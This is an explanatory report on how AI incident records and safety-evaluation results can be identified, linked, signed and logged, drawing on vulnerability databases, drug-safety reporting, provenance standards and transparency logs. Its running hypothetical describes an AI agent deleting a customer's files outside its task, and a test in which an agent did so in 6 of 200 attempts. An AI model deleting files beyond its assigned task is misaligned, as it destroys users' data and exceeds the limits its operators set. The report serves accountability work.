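GCVE puts the issuing authority's number in the identifier, so each authority only has to avoid repeating its own numbers. The recommended form is GCVE-[authority]-[year]-[number], so "GCVE-1-2026-12345" comes from authority 1, CIRCL.

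Organisations can keep the numbers they already use. The vulnerability database VulDB has authority number 100, and its *Global CVE Allocation System* explains that entry VDB-305076 becomes GCVE-100-305076. GCVE reserves authority number 0 for CVE, so CVE-2023-40224 is also GCVE-0-2023-40224. An AI scheme could bring in the AI Incident Database's existing numbers in the same way.

Two spellings for one identifier can still cause trouble. GCVE warns that software may need changes before it recognises the "GCVE-0" form. The rules for the last part of an identifier are also very loose. GCVE's *Recommendations and Best Practices for ID Allocation* (2026) accepts almost any printable characters, up to 255 in total, and lists "GCVE-65535-2021-XX-[222]_XX{1}" as a valid example. This lets organisations join easily and keep their old numbers, but people may miscopy such identifiers. AI databases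 are mostly new, so they could adopt a stricter rule.

The central part of GCVE is a directory that lists each authority's number, name and where it publishes its records. The initiative signs the directory digitally so that readers can detect tampering. GCVE (2025) compares the directory's role to that of IANA, which coordinates the allocation of internet addresses. The authorities publish the records themselves, either through an API or as a plain file. Readers download the directory, choose the authorities they trust, and collect records from them.

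If GCVE lost its funding, existing authorities could still assign numbers to vulnerabilities and publish records, but new authorities couldn't join because nobody could give them a number of their own. Copies of the directory would gradually go out of date, but the directory is much easier to copy and maintain than a full vulnerability database.

The main drawback is that one flaw can have several GCVE identifiers, none of which is the official one. This is deliberate and can happen when two researchers find a flaw independently or a vendor disagrees with a classification. An authority can also give a number to a correction, a patch or a statement about one product. The number of GCVE identifiers is therefore a count of records rather than flaws. An AI scheme could avoid this confusion by using visibly different identifiers for incidents and for records.

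GCVE is in use, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works. Dulaunoy, who belongs to the initiative, judges its design favourably but has not measured its performance. He lists better guidance on duplicates as future work, along with studies comparing GCVE's speed, coverage and error rate with those of centralised systems.

The AI Incident Database's proposed identifiers, such as "AIID:4120.2", also use a prefix for each authority. McGregor and colleagues expected other databases, perhaps one for each country, to take their own prefixes and join a federation. They did not describe a directory like GCVE's, which lists who holds each prefix and where to find the records.

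### Keeping the first number

E2B, a standard for electronic reports of suspected drug side effects, has a simple rule that reduces the number of identifiers for each case. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and manufacturers, maintains the standard.

Under E2B, a report has two main numbers. The sender's own number can change each time somebody forwards the report. The worldwide case number is assigned by the first sender, and nobody may change it afterwards. It combines a country code, the name of the company or regulator, and a local number, making it another delegated namespace.

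Suppose that a French patient has a bad reaction and that the manufacturer sends the first electronic report:

| Who sends the report | Sender's own number | Worldwide case number |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | FR-EXAMPLEPHARMA-0417 | FR-EXAMPLEPHARMA-0417 |
| National regulator | FR-REGULATOR-99231 | FR-EXAMPLEPHARMA-0417 |
| Another regulator | EU-SECONDREG-55108 | FR-EXAMPLEPHARMA-0417 |

Each organisation can file the case under its own number, and a database that receives all three reports can immediately match them to the same case.

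The rule doesn't help if the patient's doctor separately reports the reaction to the regulator, because that report gets its own worldwide number. This is one reason drug databases still need programs such as vigiMatch. E2B has fields for other known numbers and for linked reports, but somebody has to discover the connection before they can fill them in.

This rule would be easy to apply to AI incident reports. A developer would assign each incident a number when first recording it, then include that number in its public statement and in any filing with a regulator. The OECD's reporting form has no field for another database's number and would need one.

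### Three kinds of link

When one incident already has several identifiers, a link can connect them. The Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format has three kinds of link for software flaws. *Open Source Vulnerability format* (Chang and Cox, 2026) lists prefixes for about 40 databases that use the format or that its records refer to. New databases can add themselves by proposing a change to the document.

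Two properties determine what a program can infer from a link. A link is symmetric if it holds in both directions, as "is married to" does. It is transitive if linking A to B and B to C means that A is also linked to C, as with "is an ancestor of".

| OSV field | Meaning | Symmetric? | Transitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliases | The two records describe the same flaw | Yes | Yes |
| Upstream | This record covers a flaw that the other record describes at its source | No | Yes |
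| Related | The flaws are similar or connected in some other way | Yes | No |

Under OSV's test, two records are aliases only if every piece of software is affected by both flaws or by neither, and a patch that fixes one flaw also fixes the other and nothing else.

The upstream field is the newest of the three. Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu include software that other people wrote and often adapt the fixes to their own versions, so one CVE can need a different fix in each distribution. Lowe and Gong (2025) explain in *Supporting the upstream field in OSV* that a user who scanned a single system could see the original CVE, Ubuntu's entry for tracking it and Ubuntu's notice of the fix, all for the same flaw. With upstream links, the scanner can show only the notice and group the other two under it.

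AI records would need slightly different links, but transitivity and symmetry matter for them too. "Built on" should be transitive and not symmetric. Claude Security is built on Mythos 5.1, which is built on a checkpoint, so Claude Security is built on that checkpoint too. Fable 5.1 is built on the same checkpoint, but this doesn't make it an alias of Mythos 5.1. Two models could reasonably be treated as aliases if every finding about one must also be true of the other. Two incident records could be treated as aliases if they cover exactly the same event and the same victims.

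### How one wrong alias merges two incidents

Because aliases are symmetric and transitive, a mistake can spread to records whose owners did nothing wrong. Suppose that criminals use cloned voices to trick people into sending money, and that three databases have these records:

- "NEWS:900" covers the whole campaign, which cost its victims €2 million.
- "BANK:17" covers Ana, who lost €40,000.
- "POLICE:52" covers Ben, who lost €5,000.

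An editor at the news database wants to connect the records and lists BANK:17 and POLICE:52 as aliases of NEWS:900. A program that reads these links reasons as follows:

1. BANK:17 is the same incident as NEWS:900, because aliases are symmetric.
2. NEWS:900 is the same incident as POLICE:52.
3. BANK:17 is therefore the same incident as POLICE:52, because aliases are transitive.

The program now treats Ana's and Ben's cases as one incident with three contradictory losses. Neither the bank nor the police claimed the cases were the same, and neither can fix the error by editing its own record. If the editor had recorded each case as "part of" the campaign, the program would have kept them separate, because two parts of one campaign can be different incidents.

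The same thing could easily happen with Anthropic's three break-ins. If somebody declared the OECD's single July entry an alias of each of the three AI Incident Database records, the three incidents would merge into one.

In one such case, a user noticed in 2024 that OSV.dev, a public database that combines records in the OSV format, had dropped the aliases of a flaw in a package for the Go programming language. The discussion in OSV.dev's *Always return the upstream aliases when no alias groups are generated* traced the problem to Chainguard, a software package supplier. About 30 of Chainguard's advisories listed CVE-2024-6104 as an alias because each covered a different package containing the same vulnerable component.

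The rule for aliases made all 30 aliases of one another, which implied more than 400 links that nobody had stated. OSV.dev's software detected that the group was suspiciously large and did not create it. This avoided a false merger but also removed the correct aliases from the Go record. Chainguard moved its links to the `related` field and later began to support the `upstream` field.

Chainguard's staff had read the definition of an alias and found it ambiguous, so they weren't simply careless. Others also disagree about what counts as an alias. Go's *data/reports*, a note on a change to the Go project's vulnerability database, mentions pairs that OSV.dev treated as aliases but Go's maintainers considered only related. Dependency-Track, a tool for monitoring software components, also warns users that aliases sometimes include flaws that are only related.

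A limit on group size is a useful alarm, but it wouldn't catch the error with Ana and Ben, whose group has only three records. GCVE's "not equal" link could. If the police had stated that POLICE:52 was not equal to BANK:17, a program could detect that the chain of aliases contradicted this and flag it for a person to check. GCVE's other link types include "equal", "subset", "superset" and "overlap".

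It also helps to store each link with the name of whoever stated it, and to keep the original records when grouping them. Then, if the news editor withdraws one bad alias, a program can regroup the records and separate Ana's case from Ben's.

### FLARE-AI

Records are easier to link if the first report of a problem already includes an identifier. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form by Longpre and colleagues, assigns each report an identifier before it goes to anyone.

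They designed it after surveying 12 reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems differed in which reports they accepted and how they handled them. Eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, nine offered a way to make a problem public, and only three accepted anonymous reports. Google's programme for rewarding people who report flaws recognised four kinds of prompt-based attack but accepted reports of only three.

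Developers rarely pass reports on to each other, so someone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a separate form for each company. Those reports could later look like separate discoveries because no shared number connected them.

FLARE-AI lets a person report a problem to several organizations with one form. Only six fields are required because the experts who would write reports wanted a short form, but a full report can have up to 30 because those who would receive reports wanted plenty of detail. The software suggests recipients based on the model and the type of problem, and the person can select from dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. It then sends the report through each recipient's API or official email address.

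The report is available in JSON-LD, a form of JSON in which the things described can have web addresses as identifiers. If two reports use the same address for a model, a program can tell that they mean the same one. Here is a shortened version of Longpre and colleagues' example:

```json
{
  "@type": "flare:AIFlawReport",
  "schema:identifier": "2e98e6e3-7a4c-4f5b-9d2e-8c1a6b3f4e7d",
  "schema:dateCreated": "2025-09-18T18:15:04.634293",
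  "flare:aiSystem": [
    {
      "name": "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)",
      "version": "GPT-3.5-Turbo"
    }
  ],
  "flare:severity": "high"
}
```

The long identifier is a UUID. The full report also has a web address on FLARE-AI's site that ends in the same UUID, so it combines two of the four methods.

By default, FLARE-AI's server does not store the report, which avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws that would attract hackers. Users can download the report and either keep it private or send it to recipients themselves. If neither FLARE-AI nor a recipient publishes the report, its web address presumably won't open a report, but anyone with a copy can still use the UUID to identify it.

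FLARE-AI removes the need to fill in many forms and gives every copy of a report the same identifier. It can convert reports into the formats that some recipients use. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. Its developers have tested prototypes with security researchers, but have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

A developer may file a report as ticket 7715 while an incident database files the same report as incident 2040. If they discard the UUID, nobody can tell from these numbers that both records came from one report. E2B's rule would fix this by letting each recipient use its own number but requiring it to keep the original identifier and include it whenever it publishes or forwards the report.

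Two people who discover the same flaw will create two UUIDs. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested software that compares the reports' meaning. Coordinating bodies asked for a field showing whether the reporter had already told another organisation. Neither feature appears in the published list of major design changes.

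FLARE-AI doesn't settle which model a report is about, either. The example identifies the model by the address of OpenAI's documentation page for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which specifies a named version rather than a checkpoint. The description also covers attacks on two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but the system field lists only GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a program that searched that field for reports on ada would miss this one.

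FLARE-AI does not prepare filings for regulators. A developer that had to report an incident under California's SB 53 would itself have to file that report separately and add the UUID.

### A worked exchange

Three organisations could use the parts described so far to connect their records, although no such exchange seems to exist yet for AI. Suppose an AI agent from a developer called Examplelab deletes a bookkeeping firm's files while tidying the firm's cloud storage. Examplelab records the incident, gives it a number, and tells the firm. A journalist quotes the number in an article, and an editor at an incident database copies it from there. Separately, a government institute has already tested an agent built on the same checkpoint.

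| Holder | Identifier | What the public record contains | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examplelab | examplelab:inc-31 | An agent deleted a customer's files on 3 May | Involves examplelab:sys-207, which is built on examplelab:ckpt-4821 |
| Institute | institute:run-88 | In an April test, an agent deleted files outside its task in 6 of 200 attempts, with requests for confirmation turned off | Tested examplelab:sys-198, which is built on examplelab:ckpt-4821 |
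| Incident database | aidb:512 | A newspaper reported on 10 May that an AI agent had deleted a bookkeeping firm's files | Alias of examplelab:inc-31 |

A reader who has seen only "aidb:512" can join the three records like this:

1. The reader looks up "aidb" in a public directory of prefixes, finds where the database publishes its records, and downloads number 512.
2. That record has an alias, examplelab:inc-31. The reader finds Examplelab in the same directory and downloads its record, which gives the deployed system and the checkpoint.
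3. The reader searches for other records that mention examplelab:ckpt-4821 and finds the institute's test.

The third step is harder than it looks because the institute's record links to the checkpoint, but Examplelab's record does not list everybody who has tested the model. The reader has to download and search the records of every institute they trust, or use an index made by somebody else.

GCVE has the same problem and addresses it with a public website that collects and connects records from more than 25 sources. The site resembles a central store, but its copies are not authoritative. Anyone can build another from the original records, and GCVE encourages other organisations to run their own.

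After joining the records, the reader knows that aidb:512 and examplelab:inc-31 describe the same incident and should count it once. Their dates differ because one is the date of the deletion and the other is the date of the article. The institute's record describes a test in April, which is a different event from the accident in May, so it is not an alias of either record and is linked to them only through the checkpoint.

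Before the accident, the institute found that sys-198, an agent built on this checkpoint, deleted files outside its task in 3% of attempts. The test doesn't show how often sys-207 does so, because the institute tested sys-198 instead, with requests for confirmation turned off. The reader could now ask Examplelab whether sys-207 asked the bookkeeping firm for confirmation before it deleted the files.

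None of the three organisations had to hand over a confidential file to link their records. Examplelab can keep its full record, with the customer's name and the agent's logs, on its own servers and publish only the short version. If it later finds that the deletion happened on 2 May, it can correct the date in its own record. The other two organisations don't have to change anything, because the identifiers they link to stay the same.

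## Proving who reported what, and when

In the deleted-files example, a reader could join three records because each publisher quoted the right identifiers. But anyone can type "institute:run-88" at the top of a file, so the reader also needs to know that the institute wrote the record and that nobody has since changed "6 of 200 attempts". This information is part of the record's provenance, the documented history of who made it, when and from what evidence, and what anyone has changed since.

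### The chain behind a score

PROV is a general vocabulary for describing such histories, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define its three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a model or a score.
- An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

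An AI agent that somebody is testing would normally be an entity in this vocabulary, and the evaluator would be the agent. The institute's test would look like this:

| Item | Type | Link |
|---|---|---|
| examplelab:ckpt-4821 | Entity | Attributed to Examplelab |
| examplelab:sys-198 | Entity | Derived from ckpt-4821 |
| institute:run-88 | Activity | Used sys-198; associated with the institute |
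| Log of 200 attempts | Entity | Generated by run-88 |
| Scoring | Activity | Used the log |
| Score of 6 in 200 | Entity | Generated by the scoring |
| Published report | Entity | Derived from the score; attributed to the institute |

A reader who doubts the report can trace the links back to the log and the model. The chain can include a log that outsiders aren't allowed to open, because PROV refers to things by their identifiers.

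Moreau and Missier note that a car in Boston may be a different entity from the same car in Cambridge, because location is one of its fixed aspects. Likewise, sys-198 with confirmation requests turned on would be a different entity from the system the institute tested. If a contractor had run the test, PROV could record that the contractor "acted on behalf of" the institute, and the institute would keep some of the responsibility.

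PROV also distinguishes using something from deriving something from it. An evaluator might read the logs of five runs but take the published score from only one. A complete history would list all five logs as used and the score as derived from that one, so a careful reader would know to ask about the other four.

Histories can also disagree, so PROV lets an author group statements into a bundle with its own author and date. If Examplelab and the institute described run-88 differently, a reader could at least see who wrote each description. But anyone can write a false description in the institute's name, so the institute also has to sign its own descriptions.

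### What an evaluator would sign

An attestation is a digitally signed statement by a named party about something specified by its identifier. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Changing even one character of the statement makes the check fail.

Software developers already use a format for attestations from in-toto, an open-source project that helps people check how software was made. The main fields in in-toto's *Statement layer specification* are the subject, with a name and a hash, the type of claim, and the claim itself. Put into words, the institute's attestation might read:

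> In April, the institute ran version 2 of its file-deletion test on examplelab:sys-198, under the identifier institute:run-88. With confirmation requests turned off, the agent deleted files outside its task in 6 of 200 attempts. The SHA-256 hash of the complete log begins 9f3c41. Examplelab states that the system is built on examplelab:ckpt-4821.

A real attestation would include the whole hash. The second sentence attributes the checkpoint to Examplelab because the institute can't inspect closed weights. That sentence could also quote the commitment Examplelab had published for the weights.

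The log would be a better subject for this attestation than the model, because in-toto matches subjects only by their hashes and the institute can hash its own log. The model's identifier would go in the claim. The in-toto maintainers have approved claim formats for some common uses, and evaluators could agree on a format with the same fields as Every Eval Ever.

Readers also have to know that the public key belongs to the institute. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the signer's software creates a new pair of keys and proves who is signing through an existing login, such as an email account. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to that account. The software signs the file and throws the private key away, so the institute has no long-term private key to lose. The software also records the signature in a public log.

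The weak point is the login, because anyone who took over an employee's account could sign as that employee. Sigstore also logs the certificates it issues, so the institute could look for any it hadn't requested.

### Append-only logs

A signature does not show when it was made. Suppose Examplelab complains about the result, and the institute quietly replaces its attestation with one that has the old date and the figure "3 of 200". Both signatures are valid, and a reader who sees only the second attestation has no reason to suspect a change.

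A transparency log is a public list to which the operator can add entries but from which nobody can remove or change one without detection. Browsers already rely on such logs for the certificates that prove websites' identities. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, describe a version for these certificates and note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. For an evaluation it would work like this:

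1. The institute sends its signed attestation to the log's operator.
2. The operator checks the signature and adds the attestation to the end of the list.
3. The operator combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash, the root, and signs it together with the number of entries and the time.
4. The institute receives a signed receipt.
5. Anyone can later ask the operator to prove that the attestation is in the list, and that the older entries are still the same.

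The root comes from a structure called a Merkle tree. Suppose the log has four records, R1 to R4. The operator hashes each record to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then hashes *a* and *b* together to get *g*, *c* and *d* together to get *h*, and *g* and *h* together to get the root.

```
          root
        /      \
       g        h
      / \      / \
     a   b    c   d
     |   |    |   |
    R1  R2   R3  R4
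```

The software puts a 0 byte before each record and a 1 byte before each pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. For R3, it consists of *d* and *g*. The reader hashes R3 to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *h*, and combines *g* with *h* to get a root. If this matches the signed root, R3 is in the log. The reader doesn't need to see the other three records.

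Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more hash. The proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records therefore needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose a reader saved the root on Monday, when the log had only R1, R2 and R3. Monday's root was the hash of *g* and *c*. On Tuesday the operator adds R4 and sends the reader *c*, *d* and *g*. The reader combines *g* and *c* and checks the result against Monday's root, then combines *c* and *d* to get *h*, combines *g* and *h*, and checks that result against Tuesday's root.

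If the operator had altered R2 overnight, *b* and *g* would have changed, and nobody knows how to find a set of hashes that would match both roots. The institute therefore can't replace "6 of 200" with "3 of 200" without leaving the first version in the log.

A log's timestamps are less certain than the order of its entries. Sigstore's *Security model* warns that a log's operator could forge a timestamp much more easily over a short period than over a long one. If other people saved the log's root last month, the log is good evidence that the results it contained then already existed, but it is weaker evidence that a result added today existed before 3 p.m.

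### SCITT and independent logs

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has extended this approach beyond website certificates with an architecture called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track. The document specifying how programs communicate with a SCITT log was still with the editors in late August, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*.

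*RFC 9943* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) sets out the main roles. An issuer signs a statement, a transparency service logs it and returns a receipt, and a relying party checks both before using the statement. An auditor can replay the whole log to see whether the service followed its own rules. The service must log those rules too, so it can't secretly change what it accepts. A reader can check the receipt offline, without telling the service which record they are interested in.

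Each statement names its issuer and its subject, and several issuers can agree to use one identifier for the same subject. If evaluators registered their statements under "examplelab:ckpt-4821", a reader looking for every test of ckpt-4821 could search a log for that identifier and find tests that Examplelab hadn't mentioned. The search would still miss tests in other logs or under other names.

An issuer can register the same statement with several services. A regulator, a university and an industry body could each run a log with its own rules about whom to admit, and the institute could collect a receipt from each. If the university's log closed, the other two receipts would still be valid.

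Separate logs also help with a problem that Merkle proofs don't solve. A dishonest operator could show Examplelab one list and everyone else another, each with its own root and valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem to other work and advise treating each log as a trusted third party.

One remedy is for other organisations to check the log and sign its root too. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft for website certificates, includes such extra signatures and lets the extra signers keep copies of the log. For AI records, the university's software might fetch the regulator's new root every hour, check that it is consistent with the last one, and add the university's signature. The regulator's software would do the same for the university's roots. Readers would accept only roots with both signatures.

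The regulator would then need the university's help to show people two different lists. If the regulator signed two different roots for the same number of entries, anyone with both signed roots could prove that its log had shown inconsistent lists.

These logs need to hold only hashes and signatures, so the records can stay with the organisations that wrote them. SCITT is new, and its designers give examples only from software supply chains. They consider the design suitable for other supply chains, but its use for AI safety findings is still only a possibility.

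### False statements and missing runs

A reader can use a signature and a receipt to establish who made a statement, that it was logged before certain other entries, and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, issuers can make false statements deliberately or by mistake, and registration proves only who issued them. When OpenAI misconfigured its test of Astra on health questions, it could have signed and logged the wrong scores in good faith, and every check of the signature and receipt would have succeeded.

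Issuers can also choose what to register. Suppose a system deletes files outside its task in 3% of attempts, and its developer runs a 200-attempt test five times. The count should average about 6 per test. If the developer publishes only the test with the lowest count, that count will average about 3.4, or 1.7% of attempts. The published log is complete and its signature is genuine, but the reported rate is only a little over half the true rate.

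Registering evaluations before they run makes it harder to withhold unfavorable results, and medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason. The evaluator signs a plan and adds it to a log. The plan lists the run's identifier, the system, the version of the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, and a date for publishing the result. PROV, a W3C standard for recording provenance, can link the plan to the run. After the publication date, anyone can search for plans without results and ask what happened.

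The plan needs to include the scoring rule because evaluators could otherwise choose one to suit the result. METR published all three of its estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but another evaluator might have published only the one it preferred. Evaluators should be able to change the plan in response to surprises, but they should record each change and the reason for it in the log.

A developer can get around registration by rehearsing a test in private and registering it only when it expects a good result. This is harder for an outside evaluator, because the developer controls access to the model and can see roughly how much testing has taken place. Rehearsing is also harder if somebody else keeps the test questions secret until the run. The evaluator can still register a hash of the questions, without revealing them, to show later that it didn't change them.

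Readers can strengthen the system by discounting results that nobody registered in advance. Birkholz and colleagues similarly recommend that relying parties in SCITT not accept a signed statement unless they can find a receipt from a service they trust. A regulator could require a receipt for both the plan and the result.

No general register of this kind seems to exist for AI safety evaluations. Reuel and colleagues' reporting framework covers plans made before a run, but leaves the plans themselves in separate preregistration systems that an Evaluation Card can link to.

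*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) comes closer, with a design for a public agency that uses AI to assess grant applications. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of hashes of the approved model, marking criteria, prompt template and software, and the list goes into a transparency log. Before the assessment, a protected chip reports what it has loaded, and an independent verifier compares this with the list. Applicants could then know that the agency hadn't changed its criteria after reading their applications. The same comparison could show that a safety evaluator had used the model, tasks and scoring rule in its plan.

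### Confidential evidence

Evaluators often can't publish the log because it may contain customers' data, secret test questions or working instructions for an attack. They can instead register a hash of the log now and disclose the log later, when the danger has passed or a dispute makes it necessary. SCITT allows an issuer to sign the hash of a large or sensitive file without submitting the file itself.

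The Hugging Face attack shows why timing matters. Suppose that in July OpenAI had registered a manifest hash covering all its agents' transcripts. Investigators who disagreed about the agents' motive could then have shown that the files they were reading hadn't been altered since July. If OpenAI had also let them see the manifest, they would have known how many transcripts they hadn't received.

A hash doesn't force anyone to disclose the file. If Examplelab deletes a log, the hash shows that some file existed but reveals almost nothing about what was in it. It would help if developers registered a disclosure date with the hash and left an encrypted copy of the file with another organisation.

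Sometimes only one detail is confidential. If Examplelab hashes the whole incident record as one file, removing the customer's name changes the hash, and readers can't check the rest. Examplelab can avoid this by building a small Merkle tree over the fields instead:

1. It puts the date in R1, the system in R2, the customer's name in R3 and a description of the damage in R4.
2. It adds a different secret salt to each field, hashes the fields, and signs the root.
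3. To hide the name, it publishes R1, R2 and R4 with their salts, but gives only the hash *c* for R3.
4. The reader calculates *a*, *b* and *d*, combines them with *c*, and checks the result against the signed root.

The reader can see that Examplelab withheld one field and can be confident that the other three are the ones it originally signed. The salt stops anyone from guessing the customer's name. Examplelab can later reveal the name and its salt to a court without changing anything it has published.

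Readers may still want an independent check of the hidden material. A trusted examiner could read the complete log on Examplelab's premises, confirm that its hash matches the public one, and sign a separate attestation that the log supports the published score. Birkholz and colleagues allow for an auditor with access to both the transparency service and the storage systems next to it. The public would have to trust the examiner's judgement, but could be sure which file the examiner had judged.

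Even a log of hashes can reveal information. Birkholz and colleagues warn that metadata may show the order in which people built, signed and uploaded things. If Examplelab registered 40 confidential entries on a Sunday night, competitors would probably guess that there had been an incident. Registering entries in batches at fixed times would hide some of this information.

### What has been built for AI

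*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed prototype among recent work, in which the chip running the test also checks which model is being tested. The model, test code and questions go inside a trusted execution environment, the protected area of a chip. The developer and the auditor each encrypt and upload their own material, so neither sees the other's. The protected software hashes everything, runs the test, and produces a signed statement linking the hashes to the score. The statement then goes into a transparency log.

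This design addresses the weakest sentence in the institute's attestation, which relied on Examplelab's word about the checkpoint. It also lets a customer check later that the model answering their questions is the one that was tested. It can prove that a quantised copy came from a particular original by making the copy inside the protected area and signing both hashes.

Schnabl and colleagues tried it on a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compared the protected version on Amazon's cloud with two cheaper arrangements:

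| Arrangement | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected area on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no protection | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics chip (GPU), no protection | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The protection therefore slightly more than doubled the cost. Most of the remaining difference from the GPU comes from running the model on an ordinary processor. The paper's introduction puts the overhead compared with a GPU at 21.7 times, but that figure matches the unprotected processor. By the table's prices, the protected version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the protected area and 8 minutes on the GPU.

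The GPU ran the model at higher precision and with a different context size, which accounts for its better accuracy.

Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times in a version that uses GPUs with their own protected areas. In 2025, however, such protection didn't extend across several GPUs, so it couldn't cover the largest models. Users also have to trust the hardware manufacturer.

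No frontier developer appears to publish signed safety results. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked at the evaluation services that Amazon, Google and OpenAI offered to customers, and found that none of them signed its results. It classes ordinary evaluation reports as ready to use, but signed, verifiable results as still needing research and development. The review covers only those three services, not the companies' own system cards. *AI Identity* (2026) surveyed AI agents and found that no single standard for exchanging audit logs between organisations had been widely adopted.

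Proving which model ran is the most demanding part of the prototype. Signing a finished score and registering its hash take a fraction of a second of computing, and an evaluator could do both with existing software, without waiting for protected GPUs or the developer's permission.

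## How conflicting findings are resolved

Signatures and logs can prove that two organisations made conflicting statements, but not which of them is right. To find out, a reader first has to rule out the harmless explanations for the conflict, and doing so in a fixed order saves work.

### Five checks

| Check | What the reader can conclude if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| 1. Do both findings concern the same model, test or incident? | Both may be true, and there is nothing to resolve |
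| 2. Did both organisations use the same method? | Both may be true. Each result needs its method next to it |
| 3. Did they use the same definitions and thresholds? | Both may be true. Someone with the underlying data could recount under one definition |
| 4. Is the difference larger than chance would explain? | The findings are compatible, though the true values may still differ |
| 5. Did they have the same evidence? | One may have seen something the other missed. The reader should prefer whoever had better evidence on that point |

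If every answer is yes, the organisations really contradict each other. One of them has made a mistake, or they have judged the same facts differently, and somebody has to recheck the evidence. The fourth check applies only to figures that vary by chance, such as a success rate, not to dates or motives.

Suppose two laboratories send the same 500 harmful requests to the same deployed system. Lab A reports that it refused 91% of them, and Lab B reports 84%. Lab A counted any answer that left out the dangerous details as a refusal, while Lab B counted only outright refusals. Lab A recounts under Lab B's rule and gets 85%. The remaining gap is five requests, which chance easily explains, so the reader doesn't need to look for another cause.

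The original gap of 35 requests was real, but it came from the definition and was not evidence about the model. A reader who started with the statistics would have thought the gap important, because chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in a thousand.

The answer to a check is often "unknown", which a reader shouldn't treat as a yes. Most published test results omit at least one setting needed to repeat the test, so most comparisons can't get past the second check. In those cases, the reader knows that the scores differ but not why.

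### How often scores conflict

Conflicts between published scores are rare, mainly because few people check each other's work. Reuel and colleagues found 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, and for 98.2% of them, only one party had reported a score. The lack of conflict is therefore no evidence that these scores are right.

The other 1.8% come to about 900 pairs, and in 7.2% of these the parties' scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. Differences exceeded the threshold in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model. The rates differ so much because they have different denominators, and many of the 900 pairs probably don't include two scores for the same metric. Neither rate shows how often a second laboratory would disagree with a typical published score, because people choose which models and tests to repeat.

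The threshold is also crude because it doesn't account for sampling error, which Reuel and colleagues list as a limitation. The software divides the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the metric's full range and flags the scores as divergent if the result is above 0.05. On a scale from 0 to 100, it flags any gap of more than 5 points, whether the test has 30 questions or 14,000.

On a test with 30 questions, each question is worth 3.3 points, so the software flags any difference of two or more questions. In the extreme case, where a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, it would flag two runs of the same model about 70% of the time. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a 4-point gap there means one run got about 560 more right. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, but the software would not flag it.

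A better rule would compare the gap with its standard error:

*z* = (score 1 − score 2) ÷ √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If *z* is above about 2 or below about −2, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The reader can then decide whether the gap is large enough to matter. However, the standard errors depend on the number of questions, which is often missing too. When Batzner and colleagues weighted their 31 reporting formats equally, on average only 30% of entries included the sample size.

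The formal definition of the flag can also hide disagreement between outside laboratories, because it sorts reporters into three parties (the developer, third parties and collaborations) and averages the scores within each. If one outside laboratory reported 60 and another 80, they would count as a single third party with a score of 70. A separate check for differences in set-up might still catch the disagreement. The published figure of 94 in 181 refers to organisations rather than these parties, so the software may not follow the definition exactly.

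### Testing whether a gap is larger than chance

Safety tests of AI agents often include only a few runs, because each can take hours and cost hundreds of dollars. AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The earlier checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 runs and the later one in 6 of 10.

The first check shows that AISI's two figures are for different checkpoints, so they don't contradict each other even though both appear under the name "Mythos Preview". A reader may still want to know whether the later checkpoint was better at the task, and "twice as many successes" makes it sound as though it was.

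Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare two small samples like these. It starts by assuming that the checkpoint makes no difference. The 9 successes would then fall at random among the 20 runs, which can happen in 167,960 ways:

| How the 9 successes divide between the checkpoints | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| 0 and 9, or 9 and 0 | 20 |
| 1 and 8, or 8 and 1 | 900 |
| 2 and 7, or 7 and 2 | 10,800 |
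| 3 and 6, or 6 and 3 | 50,400 |
| 4 and 5, or 5 and 4 | 105,840 |

AISI's result was a split of 3 and 6. The first four rows contain every split at least that uneven, and they add up to 62,120 ways. The two-sided *p*-value is therefore 62,120 ÷ 167,960, or about 0.37. If the checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time.

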